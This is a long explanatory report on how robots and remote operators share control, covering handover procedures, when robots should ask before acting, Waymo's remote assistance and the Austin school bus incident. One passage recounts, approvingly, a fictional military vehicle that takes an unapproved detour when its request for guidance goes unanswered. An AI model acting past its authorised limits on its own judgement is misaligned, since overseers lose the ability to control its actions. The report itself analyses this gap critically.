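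Chiou and colleagues call this a "conflict for control" and report that it left operators confused about what to do. On average, operators finished fastest when only they could switch (328 seconds, against 350 with mixed initiative and 366 with manual driving alone), but the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Mixed initiative had done better in an earlier simulation with a simpler task. It seems to work when the software is pursuing the right goal, and to get in the way when the operator has changed the goal and cannot tell the software.

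They suggest that software should infer what the operator is trying to do, explain its reasons for switching, and negotiate instead of taking over. *Negotiating Control* (2024) proposes a system in which the operator and robot settle the level of autonomy through a set protocol. Negotiation would suit disagreements that aren't urgent, provided whoever is driving keeps driving until the negotiation ends. Otherwise it would add another period in which nobody is sure who has control.

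Ensuring that only one party can move the robot is not enough to make authority clear either. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), people operated two robot arms by moving a pair of handles. When the software took over one arm, it blocked the operator's commands to that arm, checked that the switch had worked and then moved the handle with the arm so that the operator could feel the movement. The other arm stayed under manual control.

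A message on the screen also announced the change, but operators were concentrating on the camera view and overlooked it. This led to minor conflicts when the software took over unexpectedly. Operators could tell from the moving handle that the software had taken over, but they needed a signal beforehand, early enough to object.

### What a sound handover needs

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends a simple procedure for handing over control in aircraft with two sets of controls. Misunderstandings about who was flying, particularly between instructors and students, had led to numerous accidents. The pilot giving up control says, "You have the flight controls." The other replies, "I have the flight controls." The first pilot repeats the original words and looks to check that the other is flying.

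The table applies the same steps to a wheelchair that needs its rider to steer down a ramp. (The wheelchair example is invented.)

| Step | Student returns the aircraft to the instructor | Wheelchair hands the steering to its rider |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Student says, "You have the flight controls," and keeps flying | Speaker announces, "Ramp ahead. Press the button to steer," and the chair keeps steering |
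| Acceptance | Instructor says, "I have the flight controls" | Rider takes the joystick and presses the button |
| Confirmation | Student repeats the words and checks that the instructor is flying | Chair checks for a joystick signal, stops steering and announces, "You are steering" |
| Fallback if nobody accepts | Student keeps flying | Chair repeats the offer more urgently, then stops before the ramp |

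The most important rule is that the party giving up control keeps it until the other accepts. This prevents a dangerous gap in which neither party has control.

Acceptance should be an action that people seldom take by accident. Pressing a button while holding the joystick is better than just touching the joystick, and much better than letting go of it or saying nothing. George and colleagues' threshold of 0.2 newton-metres is so low that a driver could cross it without meaning to. A low threshold makes sense for an emergency override, but not as proof that the driver has agreed to take over.

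Confirmation should establish that the new party is actually in control, since people can say "I have it" out of habit. A wheelchair can check that the rider's hand is on the joystick, but not whether the rider has understood the handover. It can also check that the joystick points roughly where the chair is already going, so that the chair doesn't lurch at the changeover. The chair should also announce what the rider is taking over. If it will still brake for obstacles, "You are steering. I will still brake" is more accurate than "You are in control."

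The fallback has to be safe for the machine and the place. Stopping is usually safe for a wheelchair in a corridor, but not halfway across a road, so the chair should make its offer before it leaves the kerb. A drone can't safely stop its motors in the air. For cars with partial automation, IIHS's *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1* includes escalating alerts and emergency measures among its core principles.

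#### When there is no time to agree

A spoken exchange takes several seconds, and a car at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres in each of them, so some changes of control have to happen without agreement. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes changes with and without agreement in a mathematical model. While a robot is in control, either it keeps control, the person overrides it, or both agree to a handoff. A tired or trusting person leaves the robot in control for longer than an attentive one, who overrides it when the benefit is still small. A designer therefore can't assume that a person who hasn't intervened has judged that nothing is wrong.

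The FAA procedure also lets the instructor override the student in an emergency. The instructor takes the controls while calmly announcing it, and the student must then let go. Anxious students can be very strong, and an instructor who has to fight one for the controls may not be able to recover the aircraft.

*You have the flight controls*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, includes a flight instructor's account of a test in which a candidate's hands and feet crept back to the controls after he had supposedly given them up. The instructor concludes that both pilots must know who is *not* supposed to be in control. The same applies to a robot that takes over in an emergency. If it announces only that it is braking, the rider may keep pushing the joystick and wonder why nothing happens. Announcing "Braking. Joystick off" would also tell the rider that the joystick no longer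 works.

The FAA calls its procedure "proven" but gives no figures, and the AOPA instructor says exchanges of control fail often. AOPA's *I've got it, you've got it, who's got it?* describes botched transfers, with results ranging from a funny misunderstanding to an accident investigation. Pilots learn the words in training and practise them for years, but wheelchair riders and car drivers don't. The procedure is a sensible starting point for robots, but its record in aviation doesn't show that untrained people would follow it.

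A test of a robot's handover should therefore include offers that the user misses or refuses, as well as those they accept. Some offers should come while the user is busy with another task, as the operators in Liang and colleagues' study were when they overlooked the message on their screen.

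## Should a robot ask or announce before it acts?

A robot should ask before doing anything that would be hard to undo, and announce most other actions that could surprise someone. Asking about everything is slow and can give people a false idea of what the robot could do without them. For everyday tasks, deciding in advance what the robot may do by itself often works better.

### When a question may be an order

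Suppose someone unpacking groceries asks a household robot, "Could the medicine go in the other drawer?" They may want to know whether it would fit, want advice on where to keep it, or expect the robot to move it. If the robot moves the medicine when they only wanted advice, they may not find it when they need it. If they meant the question as an order and the robot only answers "yes", they may leave thinking the robot will move the medicine.

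People usually sort this out by convention. Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, give the example "Could you bring me a wrench?", which listeners treat as a request even though it is literally a yes/no question. The sentence about the medicine is harder to interpret because it doesn't mention the robot. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* calls this kind of ambiguity pragmatic, meaning it comes from the context.

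The problem matters more now that general language models can turn almost any sentence into movement. A robot with a fixed list of commands would probably not have responded to the question about the drawer. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid directed by OpenAI's GPT Astra. The model chooses from a library of skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer, and needs no extra training for the room the robot is in.

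In one demonstration, a person said, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" and also asked the robot to throw out the bad carton of milk. The robot located the drawer from stored images, fetched the medicine and threw out the carton. It treated the question as an order, which was surely right here. But it also had to work out which carton the person meant, and a mistake would have thrown out good milk. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, is stricter. When instructions are unclear, the robot must ask before it throws something away, changes a device's settings or touches anything private.

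If the model also chooses when to ask, the robot's authority can seem to change from one request to the next. In *Exploring Large Language Models to Facilitate Variable Autonomy for Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), simulated robots sometimes carried out a command and sometimes asked for clarification. One of them, told to pick up a key, asked for permission to approach it. A user who gets that question once may assume that the robot will never move without permission. Newer, better models may not solve this problem. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) cites a finding that rewording a request can change how often an agent acts by tens of percentage points.

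### From silent action to refusal

Roy and colleagues rank six ways for a robot to proceed, from acting without a word to asking an open question. The table adapts their list to the medicine and adds refusal. (The wording is invented.)

| Option | What the robot says | What the user learns about its authority | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act silently | Nothing | That it could act alone, but only afterwards | No delay, but the user has to notice |
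| Announce and act | "I'm moving the medicine to the left drawer." | That it has decided, but not whether they can object | A moment's attention |
| Announce with time to veto | "I'll move the medicine in ten seconds unless you say stop." | That it will act if they do nothing | A fixed wait and prompt attention |
| Ask for consent | "May I move the medicine? I'll leave it here until you answer." | That it will not act without a yes | A wait until the user answers |
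| Ask an open question | "Which drawer should the medicine go in?" | That the choice is theirs | The same wait, plus the effort of choosing |
| Refuse | "I'm not allowed to move medicine." | Where its authority ends | The user has to do the job |

The argument for letting a robot act silently is that giving it orders takes work. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, argue that people can't instruct a household robot in every action, so it should learn to see what needs doing. They measure a robot's worth as ΔV − ΔC, where ΔV is the change in the value of what gets done and ΔC is the change in the effort and other burdens of doing it, both compared with having no robot. A wrong action raises ΔC because somebody has to undo it. When they tested earlier methods on a simulated person who adapted to the robot, some added more work than they saved. Acting silently therefore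 suits actions that are easy to reverse and that the robot seldom gets wrong.

People's stated preferences are roughly consistent with this. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), participants often wanted robotic furniture to get confirmation before it moved or closed a drawer, but they welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or during routines such as taking medication.

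#### How long should a veto window be?

Because the robot treats silence as consent, a veto window has to last long enough for a busy person to hear the message, understand it and object:

window > time for the message to arrive + time to respond + time for the veto to return

In one of Roy and colleagues' experiments, people who were also doing a memory task took 8.7 seconds on average to answer a robot's open question. By then, a wheelchair that announced "Going left in five seconds" would already have been moving. If response times followed a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 2.85 seconds, only about one in ten people would have answered within five seconds. Shouting "stop" is easier than choosing between options, so more people would probably manage it, but five seconds is still short. For a remote operator with a five-second delay each way, even an instant veto would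 reach the robot ten seconds after it sent its announcement.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) raises the same problem about a weapon that selects its own targets and gives a person very little time to veto the attack. It considers whether a human really controls such a weapon, and under what conditions the person could actually use the veto. Even with more time, the person must choose between objecting at once, possibly with little evidence that anything is wrong, and waiting for evidence, when it may then be too late to object. Dekker and Woods studied this dilemma of "management by exception" in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*.

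A veto window makes sense for an action that users rarely object to and can easily reverse. Moving someone's medicine does not meet the second condition if they might look for it in the night.

### Questions the robot does not need answered

A robot can also ask a question purely to keep people aware of what it is doing. Roy and colleagues call this "performative autonomy", because the robot acts as if it were less autonomous than it is.

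In a first experiment, 263 people watched a simulated robot carry cargo around the International Space Station while they did a memory task. Every 80 seconds, the robot found a cargo berth blocked. It either solved the problem silently, proposed a solution and asked for a yes or no, or asked which of several solutions to use. From time to time, the researchers hid the picture and asked participants which of three berths was blocked. The robot always knew what to do in this experiment, but in a second one, with 318 people, it sometimes misjudged which berth was blocked or where the cargo should go.

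| Correct answers about the blocked berth | Robot acted silently | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot always right | 44% | 60% | 62% |
| Robot sometimes wrong, easy memory task | 59% | 34% | 53% |
| Robot sometimes wrong, hard memory task | 38% | 38% | 57% |

Guessing would get 33% of the answers right. If we correct for that, about 16% of the answers in the first experiment reflected real knowledge when the robot was silent, compared with more than 40% when it asked either kind of question. People didn't report a higher mental workload when the robot asked.

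The second experiment is less encouraging, particularly for yes/no questions, which are how a robot would normally ask for consent. When the memory task was easy, people who got yes/no questions did no better than guessing. Their replies led to the best action only 54% of the time, compared with 78% for open questions, and took 15.9 seconds instead of 8.7. Roy and colleagues suggest that a yes/no question takes more thought because people have to find the best option, compare it with the robot's proposal and perhaps correct the robot. One advantage of a yes/no question is that a bad proposal shows people that the robot is mistaken.

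These experiments don't show that asking works better than announcing, because the robot never simply announced what it was doing. The questions may have helped just by drawing attention to the blocked berth.

*Worth the Wait* (Sousa Silva, Lieng and colleagues), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, did include announcements but did not measure awareness. Sixty people played a game in which a robot in another room collected the resources they needed. The robot announced each switch to a new resource, asked for a yes or no, or asked which resource to collect. Messages took 0, 5 or 10 seconds to travel each way.

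| | Announcement | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish, no delay | 376 seconds | 395 seconds | 434 seconds |
| Time to finish, 10-second delay | 495 seconds | 589 seconds | 651 seconds |
| Rating as a teammate (1–5), no delay | 3.93 | 4.05 | 4.13 |
| Rating as a teammate (1–5), 10-second delay | 2.33 | 3.10 | 3.83 |
| How necessary people thought their input was (1–5), all delays | 2.50 | 3.32 | 3.98 |

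With no delay, the game took 15% longer when the robot asked open questions than when it announced its actions. With a 10-second delay, the difference was 32%, but people much preferred the robot that asked. Sousa Silva and colleagues suspect that people feel the loss of control more when the robot is slow to respond.

#### Does an unnecessary question mislead people?

The last row of the table supports an objection to performative autonomy. The more the robot asked, the more people thought it needed them, even though it could choose the right resource by itself in every version of the game. *Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used the same game with 76 people, who also rated the robot as less autonomous when it asked: 4.10 out of 7 with open questions and 4.43 with yes/no questions, compared with 4.86 with announcements. They thought it was less able to make its own choices,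 although the differences were modest.

One reply is that the robot misled people more about its ability than about its authority. After asking, it waited for the player's answer, so at that moment it would not act without them. A question does misstate the robot's authority if the robot will go ahead whatever the answer, or if it does the same thing next time without asking. Roy and colleagues' strategy risks the second problem, because they want robots to ask only about some important decisions. A user who has answered three questions about the medicine could reasonably expect to be asked a fourth time, when the robot might instead act without asking.

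The robot could avoid this by being open about why it is asking: "I can choose a drawer myself, but you should know where your medicine is. Left or right?" Nobody in these experiments heard such a message. People who know that the robot doesn't need their answer may give it less thought, which would defeat the purpose of asking.

### Say what the robot cannot do

People seem more willing to help a robot when it states its limitations, but not when it states its intentions. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (Cameron, Loh and colleagues, 2016), 364 people watched a 90-second video of a robot leading a visitor through a building. The robot could not press the lift buttons, so it asked the visitor to do it. Depending on the version, the robot stated its limitations (for example, that it couldn't quite reach the buttons), its intentions (for example, that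 it wanted the button pressed "to call the lift"), both or neither.

On a scale from 1 to 7, viewers then rated how unclear it was whether, why, when and how they might need to help. Stating the robot's limitations cut the average from 3.52 to 1.87. Stating its intentions made no difference overall, but slightly raised the average when the robot didn't state its limitations (3.72, compared with 3.32 when it stated neither).

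This makes sense because people in a lift already know what the buttons are for, but not why a robot that can cross a building needs help pressing one. The robot's limitation explains why it is their turn to act.

The study measured whether people understood a request for help, which is narrower than whether they knew what the robot was allowed to do. The request also concerned the robot's ability to reach a button, not its authority. Stating a limit on authority, such as "I'm not allowed to move medicine unless you say so," would probably help too, but the study didn't test this. The result is still a reason to doubt that "I'm going to the kitchen" tells people enough. They may also need to hear what the robot will not do without them.

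### Weighing the cost of a question

Derner's CATWAY, a program that sits between a language model and a robot's skills, asks only when a question seems worth its cost. It estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. "Unsafe" includes orders from people who aren't entitled to give them. Each combination of action and condition has a cost, which the robot's operator can change:

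| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY multiplies each cost by the probability of that condition, adds up each row and takes the action with the lowest total. Suppose that it considers an instruction to move the medicine 90% likely to be clear, 9% likely to be ambiguous and 1% likely to be unsafe. The expected cost of executing it is:

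0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.65

The table compares this with two other invented cases. In the second, the speaker may be a visitor with no right to give the order.

| Clear | Ambiguous | Unsafe | Cost of executing | Cost of asking | Cost of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.65 | 0.92 | 3.87 | Execute |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 1.85 | 1.08 | 3.63 | Ask |
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 14.00 | 1.70 | 1.20 | Refuse |

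The first two instructions are equally likely to be clear, but CATWAY treats them differently because of what could go wrong. If an instruction might be ambiguous but not unsafe, CATWAY acts when the estimated probability that it is clear exceeds 83%. If the instruction might be unsafe but not ambiguous, the threshold is nearly 95%.

CATWAY gets the probabilities by having the language model classify the instruction ten times and then score it for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A formula fitted to 432 household instructions combines the results. Derner tested it with three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. On new household instructions, CATWAY's average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the model chose an action itself and 0.57 when it chose with the costs listed in its prompt. CATWAY's advantage over the prompt listing the costs was less consistent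 for other kinds of robot. It executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions, even when a scripted user insisted, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead."

The drawback was more interruptions. CATWAY asked questions about 29% of the household instructions and executed only 72% of the clear ones, while the models on their own asked about 23% and executed 92%. With CATWAY, someone who gave 50 clear instructions a day would get about 14 needless questions or refusals. The tests were entirely in text, so they don't show how people would react to questions from a physical robot.

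#### When people say yes out of habit

Frequent questions can train people to approve without thinking. CATWAY doesn't account for this, because it assigns every needless question a penalty of 1, no matter how many the robot has already asked that day.

The effect could be large. The penalty of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction is 1 for the question plus 0.05 × 20 for the one-in-20 chance that the robot carries out the instruction once the user confirms it. If the robot carried out half of the unsafe instructions that users confirmed, the penalty would be 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11. In the case of the possible visitor, asking would then have an expected penalty of 1.89, slightly more than executing the instruction straight away. CATWAY guards against this by assessing the instruction again after the user replies, so a yes alone is not enough for the robot to act.

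Roy and colleagues recommend asking seldom, and only about important decisions. Open questions such as "Which drawer?" should also help, because people can't answer them with an automatic yes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI agents that write and test software, argues that people who must approve many actions catch fewer problems than people who check a sample of what an agent does within well-defined limits. It recommends widening those limits, with a named person answerable for each change, instead of letting approvals become careless. Robots can cause irreversible physical harm, so the argument applies only to their safer actions.

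### Settling the robot's authority in advance

If users delegate in advance, one agreement can replace many small questions. The agreement should state what the robot may decide alone, which deviations it must report and when it must stop.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that commanders give machines a purpose and limits, as they do with human subordinates, and leave the details to the machine. In its fictional example, a driverless military vehicle takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle proposes three routes, and the commander chooses a partly hidden one. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, report at once if the risk of detection rises above normal, and send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. Before leaving, the vehicle repeats the mission back so the commander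 can catch any misunderstanding.

On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2–3% to the journey, so the vehicle carries on and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway and is already partway round when the commander's approval arrives.

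Hepworth and colleagues present this as good judgement because the detour served the commander's purpose of saving the soldier's life. That's fair, since waiting at the tree might have killed him. But the story also shows that authority ambiguity can remain after a careful briefing. The orders required a notification and a recommendation, but did not say whether the vehicle had to wait for a reply or what it should do without one. If the commander believed that the vehicle would wait, they were wrong about its authority while the soldier's life was at risk. One more sentence in the orders would have settled this: "If you can't reach me within a minute, take the quickest covered route."

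The 5% limit is also ambiguous. It applies to changes of route, so it doesn't clearly cover slowing down, and it doesn't specify whether delays are counted separately or together. Two detours of 3% would each stay within the limit but together exceed it. A limit on the total delay would be clearer.

Automated laboratories already use more exact agreements. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a person approves an experiment's aim, method, permitted samples and budget once. The software agent may then run the samples and repeat failed measurements, but it can't exceed the budget or choose an unapproved sample. The person can withdraw some of the agent's permissions at any time, and the change applies from its next action. A stop control cancels what the agent is doing, but not an injection that the instrument has already begun. People who use a stop control need to know what it can't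 cancel. On a household robot, for example, it can't stop a carton from falling once the robot has let go of it over the bin.

*PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an agent that runs an instrument for analysing materials. Its checks are scheduled at planned points because a pause at the wrong moment could spoil the experiment. At each check, the agent accepts the result, adjusts a setting, retries within a limit, or stops and calls a person, then waits for instructions. Waiting would be a bad default for an ambulance, where delay can harm the patient.

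At home, the whole agreement could be short: "Put the groceries wherever they fit. Tell me if you move anything I use every day. Ask before you touch medicine or throw anything away, and if I don't answer, leave it where it is." The last clause matters as much as the others because it covers what happens when nobody answers, which the commander's orders left out.

People forget what they have agreed to, and visitors never heard the agreement. A reminder when the robot acts would help, such as "Moving the cereal to the top shelf, as you said I could." There is some evidence that people would accept both the earlier request and the reminder. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025), researchers asked 200 people when a robot coach should request permission to share their data. 100 wanted the request both beforehand and at the moment of sharing, 99 wanted it only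 beforehand, and one wanted it only at the moment of sharing.

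## How can people tell whether software or a remote person is in charge?

People usually can't tell whether software or a remote person is in charge unless the company that runs the machine tells them. A robotaxi paused at a junction looks the same whether its software is still processing the situation or it is waiting for an answer from a person hundreds of miles away. People nearby may want to know because it affects who can see them, whom they can appeal to and who could stop the machine.

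A remote person can steer the machine directly (teleoperation) or only supply information or suggestions while the machine controls its own motion (remote assistance). The software may also work without human help. One vehicle can use all three arrangements in a single trip.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run automated vehicles what their remote staff may do. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, answered that its specialists can only give information or advice. The table summarises all seven replies.

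| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they move the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own proposals | No |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No |
| Zoox | Assess a scene or suggest a path | No |
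| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Only by prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short distance | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

Tesla's remote staff can drive the car only after other options have failed, and the car must be stationary when they take over. A passenger would still have good reason to want to know when they are driving. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay, so a slow connection matters far more than it does when staff are advising a stationary car.

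None of the replies describes a signal that tells riders or bystanders when a remote person is helping, though Markey did not ask about one in his 14 questions. A turquoise marker lamp would presumably stay lit during remote assistance, since the software is still driving, so it wouldn't show that a person is helping.

### Waymo's position

On 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of the people who guide its robotaxis work in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey called this "completely unacceptable", according to the newsletter Changing Lanes. The newsletter saw little scandal in the disclosure because remote assistance was already public knowledge. Waymo had described its system in a 2024 blog post.

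Two weeks later, Waymo set out its position in *Advice, not control* (2026) and in a longer letter to Markey. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of agents, and one who is certified for that kind of request responds. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, usually for a matter of seconds. It then uses or rejects the answer, and the agent returns to the pool. In the letter, Waymo stresses that agents do not watch the cars and wait for something to go wrong, and adds that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

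Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The agents only gave advice, with one exception. If a car had stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States could prompt it to move off the road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said that nobody had ever used this tool outside training.

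Seventy people can't be driving 3,000 cars, so the figures support Waymo's claim that it has no hidden drivers. They say less about how often the cars need help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of work a week, and Waymo gave 400,000 rides a week:

42,000,000 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 105 seconds of agent time per ride

If each request took 20 seconds, agents would have time for about five requests per ride. The true number is probably much lower because agents also have idle time and other tasks, but frequent help can't be ruled out from the staffing figures alone.

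Waymo declined to give the number of requests. It argued that the raw count is "not material" to understanding how well its system performs, and that disclosing the frequency would give competitors deep insight into its engineering progress. These arguments are hard to reconcile. A count may be a poor measure of safety, since a cautious car might make more requests, but Waymo could have published it with that explanation.

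### What Markey's investigation found

The other six companies declined as well. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* presents these refusals as its main finding and argues that the public can't judge how autonomous the cars are without the withheld information. Earlier figures had not settled the matter. In a footnote to the letter that opened the investigation, Markey's office cited an anonymous former Waymo operator who reported intervening about 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles during 2020. Markey's office called the discrepancy unexplained, though the two figures may count different things.

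Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas, and those staff hold Philippine driving licences. The report objects to the foreign licences and to the longer connection delay, which is typically 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for Waymo's American centres. The objection about licences seems reasonable for agents who interpret American road signs. The objection about delay is weaker, because an agent who takes several seconds to read and answer a question adds far more delay than the extra tenth of a second. The report also acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

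Markey planned legislation on the location and qualifications of remote staff, connection delays and reporting. Such rules could improve the staff's work, but a rider would also need to know when remote staff are involved.

### Being in charge and doing the task

Waymo told the senators that its vehicle is "always in charge of the dynamic driving task", meaning the moment-to-moment work of driving. The safety researcher Phil Koopman replied in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of a task is different from performing it. If a remote person tells the car what colour a traffic light is, that person has done part of the driving. Koopman says this happened in a reported Waymo mishap.

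Waymo had also described the remote person's answer as "just one additional input". Koopman points out that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is one input among many too. He suggests that a Waymo could be considered to drop to Level 2 for the few tens of seconds when it is seeking help.

Level 2 seems the wrong label, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the road throughout and can brake, while Waymo's agents do neither. An outside audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD also concluded that the agents' work met the industry's definition of remote assistance. But that doesn't answer Koopman's main point, because the definition allows a person to supply information that the car then acts on. The software can therefore have all the authority to execute a manoeuvre while a remote person decides something the manoeuvre depends on.

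### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), this is what followed:

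1. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
2. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another vehicle passed the bus.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo set off and passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out.
6. The vehicle behind it did the same.

Nobody was hurt. The agent's answer was wrong, and the car acted on it.

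Markey's report uses the case to cast doubt on the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It also raises the questions of whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection caused the mistake. The agent probably had a licence, since they were in Michigan and Waymo requires its agents to be licensed. A slow connection also seems unlikely to be the cause, because a short delay wouldn't explain the mistake if the stop arms were out the whole time. Bringing every remote job back to the United States would not have prevented the mistake, because this agent was already there.

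Remote staff were not to blame for the whole series of school bus incidents. NHTSA opened the first investigation in October 2025, after a case in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over a software defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus and then moved off before its signals had ended.

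Waymo said it had updated every affected car by mid-November. But the Austin case came two months later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the update.

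In another Austin incident, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Pedestrians generally take a stopped car as a sign that it is giving way. A robotaxi may also stop to wait for an answer from a remote person, and a child at the kerb can't tell why it has stopped.

### When an answer settles the outcome

Waymo's argument that its agents only advise depends on the car's ability to reject what they tell it. This ability is a safeguard for some kinds of help. For example, if an agent suggests a path round an obstacle, the car can check the path with its own sensors. Waymo has published a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to ride into that route.

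An answer to a factual question is harder to check. The Austin car could detect that the road ahead was clear enough to drive on, but whether it was allowed to proceed depended on what the lights and arms meant. If its software could have established this reliably, it would have had little need for the agent. The car is therefore least able to reject advice on the questions for which it most needs the agent.

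Here too, advice worked as a decision, but the roles were reversed. The human gave the advice, and the machine accepted it without checking it. Although the car formally had all the authority, a person who could not steer or brake seems to have determined whether it drove past the bus.

The car might have gone even without the agent's wrong answer. The recalled software had made cars do the same with no mention of a wrong answer, and the update may not have fixed it. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. One test would be to replay the scene in simulation, once with the answer "Yes" and once with no answer. If the car stays put both times, the agent's "No" decided the outcome.

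The overrule rate would show whether this was a rare event. Companies could measure it by planting wrong answers in simulations and counting how many the software rejects. They could count suggested paths and factual questions separately, because a car that rejects 99% of bad paths might reject very few wrong answers about school buses. All seven companies assured Markey that their systems would refuse unsafe guidance, but none gave a figure.

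A car could also treat the two possible answers differently. "Yes" would only keep it waiting a little longer, but "no" could put a child at risk, so the software might require a second agent to confirm a "no", or wait until the bus's lights have gone out. Some wrong answers would then leave a robotaxi blocking the road for longer than necessary, which seems acceptable beside a school bus.

### Operators inside the home

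A person operating a home robot remotely may be able to see inside the user's bedroom. The best-known example is NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. According to *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026), NEO was due to reach American homes in late 2026. It would not be fully autonomous at first, so operators would control it, which raised doubts about privacy. By October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) described a robot that was already on sale and controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

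Buyers who have read this know that a person will sometimes control the robot, but they may not have learned it from the advertising. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos by robot makers for a statement that the robot was acting by itself. Three had one, all from Figure, one was partly labelled, five had none, and the tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check. 1X's post of its NEO launch video on X had been displayed 69 million times, with no such label in the text. Without a label, viewers have to guess whether a person is steering, and a smooth performance makes it easy to credit the software, though a missing label doesn't show that anyone was steering.

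Someone who walks out of the shower also needs to know whether a robot has a remote operator now, not just that it sometimes has one. A light on the robot would show this if it came on whenever a remote person could see through the cameras, even while the robot was standing still. Like the proposed marker lamps for cars, the light should have no manual switch. A spoken message when the operator connects, such as "A remote operator can now see and hear this room," would help people who don't know what the light means.

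The buyer's agreement can't cover everyone in the room. Guests, children and visiting carers have agreed to nothing, and a robot hired for a single cleaning visit may be new to the whole household. People may also agree to some things but not others. A person might let an operator load the dishwasher but not open the medicine drawer, or accept a live view but not a recording. Companies have a reason to want recordings, because Yamamoto, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator*, note that data from remote operation can help robots learn. Householders should be able to refuse that use of their data separately.

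Householders could give permission in two stages, as half the participants in the study of robot well-being coaches preferred. Householders would agree beforehand which rooms and tasks are open to operators, then approve each connection as it happens.

A handover to an operator can also break the household's agreement with the software. Suppose the owner has told the robot to ask before touching medicine. The software follows this rule, but later gets stuck and calls an operator, who doesn't know the rule and moves the pills to another drawer. To the owner, it looks as if the same robot has started ignoring the rule. The operator's screen should therefore show the household's rules, and the software should keep enforcing those it can.

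### Can people tell without being told?

Much of the research in this field depends on people not being able to tell that a person is controlling the machine. The guide robot in the smoke-filled building and the "automated" Volvo in Gothenburg both had hidden operators. The researchers' success in concealing them shows that a company could do the same if it wanted to, but not that people would miss an operator whom no one had tried to hide.

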